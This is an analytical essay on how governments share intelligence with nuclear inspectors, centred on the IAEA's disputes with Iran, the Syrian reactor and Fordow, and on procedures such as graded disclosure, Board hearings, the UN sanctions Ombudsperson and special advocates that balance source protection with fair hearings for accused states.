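Iran has a point about the photographs, but inspectors collected the particles themselves rather than getting them from Israel's files. The Board could not have closed a question in 2015 about samples that inspectors did not take until 2019.

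Iran's complaint about procedure deserves more attention. According to its note, the agency had never raised the neutron sources, the uranium metal or the cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin with Iran before publishing its findings about them. If so, the agency published some of its most serious conclusions without first hearing Iran's response. The two sides contradict each other on at least one such point. The agency's report indicated that it had told Iran about particles with the same signature at the Tehran laboratory and at Turquzabad, but Iran said it had received no such information. The agency could reply that Iran had given it false or contradictory answers for years, which is a good reason to distrust Iran's response but does little to justify not asking for one.

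Several of Iran's explanations are hard to test. Inspectors looked for traces of sodium sulphate at Varamin and found none. Iran responded that this did not prove there had never been any. Iran also dismissed the link between Varamin and Turquzabad, saying it relied on a single poor-quality satellite image. This objection is fairer, though the agency also had its samples from the two sites.

Iran blamed sabotage for the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad. That is conceivable, because Israeli agents had spent most of a night inside a warehouse five kilometres from Turquzabad, and people who can cut open a row of safes unnoticed can also scatter contaminated dust. The agency also could not explain some particles at Turquzabad in which up to 18% of the uranium was the isotope U-235, against 0.7% in nature. A conversion plant like the one it describes at Varamin does not enrich uranium, so those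 particles must have come from somewhere else.

Still, saboteurs would have had to contaminate two sites with processed uranium and, if the agency is right about the match, obtain uranium with the same signature as the laboratory's. They would also have needed Iran to act suspiciously on its own, by moving containers out of Turquzabad just as Israel was drawing attention to the place. Iran says the containers were ordinary scrap-yard traffic.

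Iran said its security services had found "clues" to the sabotage, and it showed them to the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May 2025, three days before the report. The agency found the information insufficient, and Iran offered to supply more later. Here Iran was accusing a foreign intelligence service of a secret operation, based on the word of its own security services, and it too had to produce evidence that others could check.

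On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The resolution, which the IAEA quotes in a later report, cites Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities. It also states that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board noted with concern the agency's conclusion about a structured programme, but it did not need to decide whether every page from the archive was authentic, because Iran had to explain uranium that inspectors had found on its soil. The agency had similarly used its own samples to press North Korea in 1993.

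### How secret papers reached Iran

The May 2025 report also accused Iran of spying on the inspectors. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency had obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired some of its highly confidential documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. The agency wrote that this "may undermine the effective application of safeguards in Iran". It did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

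Officials who know inspectors' questions in advance can agree on their answers and clean up sites before the inspectors arrive. If the deception folders are genuine, Iran was already working to keep its accounts consistent, and the stolen questions would have made that much easier. The leak also gave governments a reason to fear that intelligence they shared with the agency could end up in Tehran.

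Iran called the accusation slander and demanded that the agency withdraw it. The agency has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot check the accusation for themselves.

### How inspectors lost access

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, starting the day after the Board's vote. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The agency stopped inspecting as soon as the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

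A law suspending Iran's cooperation with the agency took effect on 2 July. Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He had also recalled earlier resolutions calling such attacks violations of the UN Charter, but Iran evidently wanted a more direct condemnation.

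In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared facilities. Grossi told the Board that the agency had a duty to listen to Iran's concerns and to reconcile Iran's new law with its existing obligations (IAEA, 2025). Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

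In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to visit. Iran answered that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a longer war, and the agency once more stopped its work in Iran. It returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which it inspected from 1 to 3 June.

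That month Grossi said a deal then in place between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but Tehran insisted key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. No final agreement followed. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and traces the decision to the uranium particles. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against it. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi again called access "Iran's legal obligation" at the Security Council in October.

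In 2024 the agency carried out 493 inspections in Iran, according to figures Iran cited in its note. In the quarter before the Board met in November 2026, it inspected only Bushehr. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. The agency does not know how much of this uranium is left or where it is.

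The IAEA knows even less about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day of the non-compliance vote. The bombing prevented the first inspection of the plant. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Who or what caused the standoff?

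Iran blames the attacks. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the damaged sites.

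The attacks clearly caused the first interruption, since the IAEA stopped inspecting when the bombs fell, but they don't explain everything that came later. Iran agreed to inspection procedures in Cairo less than three months after the bombing, so it must have thought inspections were possible. It cancelled them in response to a Board resolution, not a new attack. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA listed 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not touched, including three units at Bushehr. Danger from rubble or unexploded bombs could not be the reason for keeping inspectors out of the untouched facilities other than Bushehr.

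Inspectors had lost some of their access before any bombing. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, after the United States had abandoned the nuclear deal, and the agency has made no complementary access visits since. Without the protocol, the agency could not have followed up a tip about another site like Turquzabad in the same way.

Iran also suggests that inspections help its enemies choose targets. In November 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Press reports of the accusation give no evidence. The best-known targets, Natanz and Fordow, were in the agency's public reports, so nobody needed a leak to find them. Iran says the attackers also hit the new plant at Isfahan, but the agency has never known exactly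 where that plant is, so it could not have passed on the location.

The timing of the first attack is also weak evidence that the Board's vote led to it, because Israel could not have planned a 12-day air campaign overnight. The vote may have influenced the date or made the attack easier to justify, but the timing alone cannot show that it did.

Iran has a stronger argument, which is that inspectors' findings could reach Washington through the agency's normal reporting, even if nobody there is a spy. Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board, and the United States is a member. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said it had no solid guarantee that Washington would not use what inspectors learned "for further attacks". It pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information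 on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran Daily had printed a similar argument in December 2025, that safeguards agreements made no provision for wartime because whatever inspectors learned would pass through the Board.

The files that UNSCOM compiled on Iraqi buildings became the basis for bombing folders, so the fear has a precedent. It matters most for the missing uranium that the agency wants to check, because inspectors cannot verify it without finding out where it is, and a country at war with Iran would want to know that too. This gives Iran a real security reason to refuse, but a government secretly preparing to build a bomb would give the same reason. The safeguards agreement remains in force, and Grossi maintains that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

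## Why do governments withhold intelligence from inspectors?

Iran and the governments that spy on it each fear that what inspectors learn from them will reach the other side. Carnegie and Carson, the political scientists who named the disclosure dilemma, use the spying governments' fear to explain why governments that know of a violation so often keep quiet about it. But it does not explain every case. The IAEA heard about the Syrian reactor only after Israel had bombed it, and better protection for sources would probably not have changed that.

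### Weighing a gain against a source

In Carnegie and Carson's theory, a government that reveals proof of a rival's violation can gain politically, because others may help punish the rival. It can also lose if the rival and others change their behaviour in response to what it reveals. They give an example from the war in Bosnia, where Germany released drone photographs of mass graves and Serbian forces went back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

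Sharing intelligence with only its closest allies rarely wins a government enough support. Carnegie and Carson point out that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board.

A government can share intelligence without making it public by giving it to an organisation that can keep secrets. Carnegie and Carson compare such an organisation to a bank vault. Its experts check the raw material against other information, and it publishes only its conclusions and its own inspectors' findings. The government that supplied the alleged studies documents used the IAEA in roughly this way, letting the agency read papers that it would not let Iran copy.

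An international organisation's safeguards for intelligence only have to make exposure less likely than open publication would. An official at one organisation told Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The organisation still keeps the information from everyone else.

Suppose, for illustration, that sharing intelligence with inspectors has a 0.6 chance of bringing a gain worth 10 and a 0.5 chance of losing a source worth 20.

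| Illustration: what the government does | Expected gain | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares with no protection | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | −4, so it stays silent |
| Shares through a secure channel that cuts the risk to 0.2 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | +2, so it shares |
| Publishes a version without the revealing details, which fewer people believe | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | −2, so it stays silent |
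| Uses the secure channel, but sharing also gives up a military surprise worth 5 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | −3, so it stays silent |

With these numbers, the government shares if it puts the risk to its source below 0.3 and has nothing else to lose.

### Did better protection lead to more sharing?

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the IAEA. They collected new data on the intelligence that governments had given the agency and compared the periods before and after the reforms of the early 1990s. In those years, the agency responded to what it had missed in Iraq by starting to accept intelligence about its members and strengthening its protection of what it received. They also examined every case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. The book version covers cases including Algeria, Iran, Syria and Taiwan.

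Carnegie and Carson (2020) report the same two results in *Nuclear Proliferation* as in their article. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

Secret tips are difficult to count. The files in Carnegie and Carson's replication data come from the IAEA and from archives such as the CIA's public reading room and the Wilson Center. A confidential briefing appears in these records only if someone later declassifies it or the IAEA mentions it. The IAEA has written more openly about member-state information since 1991, so part of the recorded increase in tips may reflect fuller reporting. Declassification probably hides some of the increase, since governments open older files first.

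A bigger problem is that much else changed at the same time. Before 1991, the agency had never made a special inspection of a suspect site, and ElBaradei later called the IAEA of that era "a beat cop with a blindfold". A government had little reason to risk a source for inspectors who could not follow up the tip. The Board later reaffirmed special inspections and approved the Additional Protocol. The agency also began using commercial satellite images and databases on nuclear trade, which the Carnegie Endowment (2012) lists among the agency's sources for judging a state. These changes made a tip more valuable. If the gain in the illustration were worth 20 instead of 10, the government would share even with no protection.

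Carnegie and Carson's book discusses another rival explanation for the extra sharing, the end of the Cold War, which they argue also made the IAEA's reforms politically possible. But then the end of the Cold War could have caused both the reforms and the extra sharing, and the reforms themselves might have contributed little.

The drop in suspected facilities is weaker evidence than the rise in sharing. Some programmes ended for other reasons. Brazil, for example, dismantled its programme in 1990, before the reforms. Some governments may also have become better at hiding theirs.

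Carnegie and Carson's best support comes from outside the nuclear field. In the mid-1990s the United States helped establish and fund a UN tribunal to try war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, but refused to give it intelligence linking top leaders to the atrocities. The tribunal then developed procedures to protect confidential material, and Washington supplied intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. The Cold War ended before the tribunal existed, so its end cannot explain this change. But NATO was bombing Yugoslavia when the tribunal indicted Milošević in May 1999, so Washington also had a new reason to help.

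Better protection probably encouraged governments to share intelligence with the IAEA, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that it was the main cause. Comparing kinds of intelligence would be a better test. If protection was the main cause, sharing of agents' reports and intercepts should have increased more than sharing of satellite pictures, which governments were less afraid to show.

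According to the Carnegie Endowment, several governments had privately briefed the IAEA on possible undeclared nuclear work in Iran since the early 1990s. The United States reportedly briefed it nearly three months before an exile group went public in August 2002. These briefings gave inspectors information, but they still needed Iran to let them into the suspected sites.

### Reasons that a secure channel cannot remove

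A secure channel helps only if the government wants the inspectors to succeed. A government usually does not want to prove a violation by an ally, and it may have enough influence over the ally to deal with the matter privately. Secrecy can also hide a source's weaknesses, as it did with the Iraqi defector known as Curveball.

A government may also keep quiet to avoid pressure to act. From 1976, countries that the United States publicly identified as seeking nuclear weapons could face sanctions under American law. An administration that wanted good relations with such a country therefore had a reason to say nothing.

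*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that publicity may also encourage others to cheat. When governments learn that cheating is common, they expect less disgrace for doing it themselves, which the article calls the pessimism mechanism. When a country learns that a neighbour is building a bomb, it may want one for protection, which the article calls the threat mechanism.

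The article models a government that wants to uphold the rules and knows that another state is breaking them, while a third state does not know. The government should expose the violation if exposure would make the violator stop or if the third state would obey the rules anyway. It should hide the violation only if the violator would not stop and learning of it would lead the third state to cheat too.

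Carnegie and Carson tested this prediction against 13 cases, counting Iraq once before 1990 and once after. They used declassified documents to establish what American officials expected at the time. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that other states would follow. In the other eight, at least one of those conditions was missing, and the United States released what it knew.

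The clearest example is American intelligence on Israel. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to force Israel to give it up. That summer he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." A State Department memo warned that if Israel's capability became known, other countries would be more likely to build weapons and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September Nixon and Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, agreed to keep the capability secret.

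Six years later, officials also feared that a South Korean bomb would lead other countries to arm. This time they expected pressure to work, because South Korea depended on American trade, aid and protection. They spoke privately to South Korea's potential suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant that could have produced plutonium, and that December it suspended the weapons programme.

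The memos are good evidence of motive because officials wrote them for one another rather than for the public. The cases also count against the simpler explanation that Washington hid its allies' programmes and exposed its enemies', since South Korea was an ally but India and Iraq were not.

But the study counts a private conversation with another government as publicity, along with a press leak or a report to an international organisation, so it cannot show whether officials would have trusted the IAEA with information they were hiding from newspapers. Of the five states whose programmes Washington concealed, only Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time. Inspectors were already working in Iraq, and American silence kept information from them.

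Iraq also complicates the claim about the IAEA's reforms. The United States went from concealing Iraq's programme to exposing it at about the time the agency was improving its protection of secrets. The publicity study does not mention that improvement and attributes the change to officials' belief, after 1990, that they could make Iraq comply.

Pakistan's case shows how hard it is to identify a single motive for withholding intelligence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries stop and punish Pakistan, but they kept the information secret. Carnegie and Carson use this silence as an example of the fear of exposing sources in one work and of the fear of encouraging other violators in another. In the second, they concede that the case had more than one sufficient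 cause. A more secure IAEA might have eased the fear of exposing sources, but it could not have removed the other causes.

Hiding violations can also backfire. If governments know that Washington conceals what it knows about some countries' nuclear programmes, they may suspect their neighbours of having secret programmes and start their own. Carnegie and Carson think this worry may be one reason states strengthened the IAEA after discovering what Iraq had been doing.

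### Dair Alzour: told after the bombing

The wish to keep the attack a surprise is a good explanation for why nobody told the IAEA about the Syrian reactor before Israel bombed it in September 2007. President George W. Bush later said he had suggested exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision. Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, rejected the idea.

Israel would have lost the advantage of surprise even if inspectors had kept its intelligence secure, because they cannot visit a building without asking the government that controls it. Syria could then have moved air defences to the site or hurried to start the reactor. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material, so Israel had reason to fear any delay.

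The silence continued for seven months after the raid, when surprise no longer mattered. American officials said in April 2008 that they had worried publicity might provoke Syria into retaliating. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the bombing until March 2018 (IAEA 2024). Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could more easily let the attack pass as long as nobody described the target.

The delay made the inspectors' work harder, because Syria had cleared the ruins before they knew where to look. With an earlier tip, the inspectors might not have been admitted any sooner, but Syria would have had to clear the site while they were asking to see it. In May 2011, after three years of work, the agency could say only that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

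More evidence came much later, after inspectors took samples in 2024 at the three other places that governments had linked to the reactor. At one of these, laboratories found many particles of chemically processed natural (unenriched) uranium, according to L'Orient Today. The agency drew no conclusion in its report about what the particles meant, and Syria's new government said it had no information that could explain them.

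President Ahmad al-Sharaa, who took power after Assad's fall, gave the agency unrestricted access to sites in Syria after meeting Grossi in June 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Inspectors returned that month to take more samples. According to Newsday, Grossi believed some of the old government's activities were "probably related to nuclear weapons".

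Syria later identified some nuclear material itself. Grossi visited a location connected with that material, as well as Dair Alzour, on 17–18 August 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When inspectors returned to Dair Alzour on 29 August, excavation had uncovered cooling equipment that the agency judged "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

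Inspectors could establish a good deal even after a bombing and a thorough clean-up, but they needed almost nineteen years and a new government willing to let them dig. Their findings also support the intelligence that governments supplied in 2008. If those governments had shared it earlier, the agency would have had a better chance of reaching the same conclusion while Assad was still in power to answer for it.

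### Fordow: watched in secret

Western governments also kept quiet for years about Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a new plant. Three days later the United States, Britain and France gave the agency their evidence, and on 25 September their leaders announced the plant's existence at a summit in Pittsburgh. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years and building a case.

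Iran might not have declared the plant without pressure. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites a report that Iran sent the letter to the IAEA only after learning that Western intelligence had found the plant. The American officials gave much the same explanation. Iran said it did not have to declare a plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material, while the IAEA said Iran had to declare it as soon as it decided to build.

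The theory fits this case quite well. While Iran believed the plant was secret, the governments watching it risked a lot by revealing what they knew, since Iran could have found their source or moved the work elsewhere. Once Iran knew the plant had been discovered, staying silent protected much less. Iran could hardly move a half-built plant out of a mountain, and the three governments wanted to counter its claim that it had come forward voluntarily.

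The governments probably had another reason to wait besides protecting their sources. An early accusation about tunnels would have been easy to deny, because a tunnel can have many uses. Waiting until the plant took shape would give them a stronger case, provided they were confident they could make the accusation before it began operating.

Waiting did less damage here than in Syria, because nobody had bombed the site. Inspectors visited in October 2009 and found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed, so they could monitor it before it enriched any uranium. However, they had not followed its construction, which left a dispute about when it began. Iran said it had chosen the site for the plant in 2007, whereas the agency had satellite images showing construction there between 2002 and 2004. An earlier tip would have let the inspectors question Iran during the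 work.

### The influence of governments that share

By choosing which secrets to share, a government also helps decide whom the inspectors investigate. Carnegie and Carson call this a side effect of their own solution. They write that states can turn the "spigot" of sensitive information on and off, and a secure channel does not stop them.

The United States has the most influence of this kind because it gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book, says this has led the agency to scrutinize countries that are not American allies, such as Iran, more closely than allies such as Pakistan. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency has no general right to look for undeclared nuclear work there, even if the United States gives it intelligence. Iraq in the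 1980s is a better example, since it had joined the treaty and the United States still did not share what it knew.

A government can exert this influence without anyone lying. Suppose five countries are cheating and a government reports only the two it dislikes. Even if inspectors investigated both fairly and reached the right conclusions, the agency's record would make those two look like the only cheats. The risk is real because the IAEA depends heavily on tips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that in Syria, North Korea and Iran the agency learned of undeclared facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence services.

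Better protection of sources may make it harder to notice that a government shares intelligence about some countries and withholds it about others. Everyone can see the difference when the United States holds a press conference about one country and says nothing about another. If it briefs a few IAEA officials in private instead, other governments see only that inspectors have started asking questions, and they cannot tell how many of those questions the United States prompted.

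## Can sources be protected while the accused gets a fair hearing?

An accusing government can reasonably ask that its source be kept safe, but not that others believe its charge without seeing any evidence. The accused state can ask to know what it supposedly did, where and when, and to answer before anyone finds against it, but it cannot expect to learn who copied a document. The inspectorate can ask governments not to use it to check their spies' leads, and not to ask it to endorse charges it has not tested.

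Protecting sources and giving the accused a fair hearing conflict less than the disputes over Iran suggest, because the accused mostly needs to know the content of an accusation, while the accuser mostly needs to hide where the information came from. The two aims conflict when the content reveals the source. Inspectorates have four main ways of dealing with this.

| Procedure | Who sees the intelligence | Who decides | How it fails | Use so far |
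|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence only as a lead | Inspectors | Inspectors, from their own evidence | Inspectors find the site cleared or closed to them | North Korea, Iraq, Iran |
| Graded disclosure | The accused, step by step | The supplier, at each step | The accused admits only what it has already seen | Improvised with Iran from 2005 |
| A small cleared group | A few of the inspectorate's staff | In effect, the same few | Nobody speaks for the accused | UNMOVIC, and less formally the IAEA |
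| A hearing before a council | The council, and so probably the accused | Governments, by vote | Accusers keep quiet | Only on paper, though the IAEA's Board has had briefings |

### Tips that only choose the site

If inspectors use a tip only to decide where to go, the accuser reveals little and the accused can answer whatever the inspectors find. Netanyahu named Turquzabad in a speech, for example, but what Iran had to explain was the uranium particles inspectors found there. Iran could question how the samples were taken or suggest an innocent origin for the particles without anyone exposing an agent. Acton thinks intelligence sharing can be made less controversial, and using tips this way is probably the easiest step.

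The rule works badly when there is nothing left to sample, as at Lavisan-Shian, or when the work never left a trace, as with computer modelling, which releases no particles. Under a strict version of the rule, the IAEA could not have concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear device, because it had seen the models only in information from governments. A strict rule would have been fairer to Iran, but it would also let a state do the theoretical work for a weapons programme with little fear of a finding.

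### Disclosure in steps

An inspectorate can begin by naming a place. If that does not settle the matter, it can describe the suspected work and its dates, then provide a summary without identifying details, then let the accused read documents under supervision. It hands over copies only as a last resort. Each step puts the accuser's sources at greater risk, so the inspectorate should have a reason for taking it.

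Iran received something like this, but nobody had planned it, and most of the documents reached Iran late. The IAEA could avoid such delays if, when a government hands over information, the two agree on what the accused may see and at what stage.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a government can start by asking the treaty's Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which has ten days to reply. The article does not require the requesting government to present its evidence at this stage. If the reply is inadequate, the council can have experts examine all the available information. The test-ban treaty has a similar procedure with a 48-hour limit for the reply. But Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) points out that this procedure has received "far less attention" than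 on-site inspections, which the treaty's organisation has practised in exercises.

A guilty state can use gradual disclosure to find out how much others know and then admit no more than that, as Iraqi officials did with Kay. Inspectors can limit this by asking for a full account before showing any documents. This also helps an innocent state, because nobody can say that it tailored its account to fit the documents.

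### A few cleared officials

An inspectorate can also restrict sensitive intelligence to a handful of its own staff, as UNMOVIC did under Blix. This limits the number of people who could expose the accuser's source, and the group can still compare a tip with the inspectorate's own records. But the accused state does not see the intelligence, so it has to trust the judgment of officials it did not choose.

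Yousry Abushady, a former section head in the IAEA's safeguards department, objected to this in a comment on Jenkins's article. He did not think a few officers should have the final say, and he wanted the Board to discuss every accusation openly. His example was the charge that Syria had secretly built a reactor, which he called false. The agency has since established that Syria was building one, so the officers he distrusted were right. But governments outside the group could not have known that when he wrote, because people who see only the conclusion of a secret assessment can't easily tell whether it was careful or biased.

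### Rauf and Kelley's hearing

In December 2015 Rauf and Kelley proposed bringing such disputes before the Board. They thought the IAEA had been "caught short" over Iran because it had no transparent way to receive or authenticate intelligence. Arms Control Law's *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* (2015) quotes their plan. The accusing government would give its information to the Director General, who would share it with the Board. The Board would hear both the accusing and the accused state, then decide what to do next, by consensus if possible and otherwise by vote.

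Rauf and Kelley took the idea from the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties. They also cited the 1993 briefing at which the Board saw American images of North Korea, and knew of no later case like it. Heinonen's 2008 briefing on Iran was fairly similar. At both briefings, however, the Secretariat presented the material and the accuser did not have to defend it.

The plan is not really in practice anywhere, because no government is known to have used either treaty's inspection procedure against another. Arms Control Law nevertheless called it "an eminently workable solution that is already in practice".

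The two treaties also differ on when the accused is heard, a difference that Rauf and Kelley's summary blurs. Under the chemical weapons treaty, neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the council's decision on whether to block an inspection, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. The accused is heard afterwards, when the council reviews the inspectors' report. Under the test-ban treaty, the hearing comes first. The text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) gives the accused up to 72 hours to explain itself. Both states may then address the council, but neither may vote.

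Hearing the accused before inspecting makes sense for a nuclear test, since nobody can remove the traces of an underground explosion in a few days. It makes much less sense for equipment that fits on a truck, like Iraq's calutrons. If the IAEA borrows from either treaty, it should probably follow the chemical weapons treaty and inspect before the hearing.

### Would accusers stop talking?

Governments would probably bring less intelligence to an open hearing than they now bring to the Secretariat, if Carnegie and Carson are right that secrecy encourages sharing. The accused may sit on the Board or have a friend there, so an accuser has to assume that anything it shows the Board will reach the accused.

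Some intelligence can be shown to the accused, such as the pictures of Yongbyon or the archive from Tehran. But a government with an agent's report would have to choose between endangering the agent and saying nothing. Governments would face the same choice if the Secretariat had to disclose where its information comes from, as Russia demands.

A hearing before the visit would also add days to the warning that any request for access already gives the accused.

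These objections are good reasons to let inspectors act on a tip without a hearing first, but they are much weaker against holding a hearing before the Board finds a state in breach. By then inspectors may have evidence of their own, and the accuser can decide whether its secret papers are worth adding. If it withholds them, the Board should give them little or no weight.

The test-ban treaty gives the accused state a simpler protection, which the IAEA could adopt without exposing anyone. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that is to run the treaty's inspections, the accused state sees the draft inspection report and has 48 hours to comment. The Director-General must attach its comments to the final version. A similar rule at the IAEA would have given Iran a chance to answer the agency's May 2025 findings before publication, or left it no grounds to complain that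 it had no such chance.

A hearing would not make governments equally able to accuse one another, and a council could consider only the charges they brought. According to FAS's *Article IV*, some states opposed inspections based on national technical means during the test-ban negotiations because they expected the countries with the best satellites to use them selectively.

### The sanctions Ombudsperson

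The UN Security Council already has an official, the Ombudsperson, who reviews secret accusations, though against individuals and groups rather than states. The Council keeps a sanctions list of people and organisations it associates with Islamic State and Al-Qaida, based partly on classified information from governments. Those on the list can ask the Ombudsperson to recommend their removal.

The Ombudsperson spends about six months collecting information from governments, then questions the petitioner and sends a report to a committee of Council members, which decides. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, reported that 71 of the 102 completed requests had succeeded. This shows that a reviewer who reads secret files can disagree with the governments that supplied them. It doesn't measure how often the original intelligence was wrong, because the Ombudsperson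 asks whether there are grounds for keeping someone on the list now, and people with hopeless cases may not apply.

By September 2024 the Ombudsperson's office had 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified information, and one ad hoc arrangement. These set out in advance how the Ombudsperson may use the material in a report. Since June 2024 petitioners have been entitled to the report, with redactions for security. Before that, they received only a summary.

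Even so, governments differ in how much they share. In the two cases Malanjum completed in the six months before his report, seven states did not answer his requests. Some of the governments that had put people on the list sent detailed information, but at least one sent only its position. The United Nations notes that many states face legal and practical obstacles to formal agreements. Malanjum would like to publish his reports on people who win their cases, but he recognises that states may then tell him less, so he suggests releasing only redacted versions.

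His most useful rule for an inspectorate is to rely only on what he gathers during the review, without assuming that the committee had better evidence when it put someone on the list. A government that withholds its evidence may therefore lose the case. At the IAEA, such a rule would stop an old allegation from gaining weight merely because governments kept repeating it.

The office has weaknesses that an inspectorate would need to avoid. Malanjum complained that it still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat, and reminded governments not to "influence or coax" him. The office is also slow. One successful petitioner, Yassine Chekkouri, waited fourteen months for a decision, and a state could remove evidence from several sites in that time. A similar reviewer could help the IAEA assess a file like the alleged studies, which the agency examined for a decade, but would be too slow to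 rule on an urgent inspection.

### Advocates who see what the accused cannot

In British courts, a closed material procedure lets the government rely on evidence that the other party may not see. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, reads the evidence and argues for the excluded party. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) describes the use of special advocates as a way to reduce the unfairness "inherent" in the procedure. Some unfairness remains because, after reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally may not discuss the case with the excluded party without permission.

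No inspectorate in the Iraq, North Korea, Syria or Iran cases had such an advocate, but the disputed documents give some idea of what one could have caught. An advocate could have asked the supplier for originals and forensic tests, and shown the leaked graph to a physicist. An advocate would also have soon discredited the Niger letters. But only Iran's own records exposed the problem with the Gchine project's number, so an advocate who could not ask Iran about the project would probably have missed it.

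British reviews of the procedure have been rather discouraging. Before Parliament created it for civil cases in 2013, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said in *Legislative Scrutiny* that it was "unpersuaded" that the government had shown a significant and growing need for it. The law required a review after five years. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, did not begin one until February 2021, according to the UK Government's *Review of closed material procedure in the Justice and Security Act 2013*. Thirty-three special advocates sent him a joint submission, which UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) called an unprecedented insiders' account of the procedure and its challenges.

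Ouseley finished his review in December 2021, but *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2023) complained that the UK Government had still not replied by November 2023. When it did reply, it maintained that the procedure properly balanced open justice with national security. McCullough, a special advocate since 2002, wrote in *Washed-up* (2024) that the government seemed to have deliberately avoided consulting the special advocates about its response. He refused to return until the government implemented Ouseley's recommendations. A system like this depends on independent lawyers being willing to take part, and they can withdraw if they think it merely lends respectability to secret evidence.

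The procedure lets a government show a judge material that it might otherwise withhold, and an international version might encourage disclosure in the same way. It would be harder to set up because the accuser would have to trust the advocate with its secrets and the accused would have to trust the advocate to argue hard. The job would probably go to someone from a country that neither side regards as hostile. The IAEA also has no judge who could order an accuser to reveal more.

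### Penalties for false accusations

Both treaties allow penalties against a government that abuses its right to request an inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council can consider making that government pay some of the cost of the inspection, which a rich country could easily afford. The test-ban treaty goes further by letting its council suspend a government's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. No occasion to impose any of these penalties has arisen.

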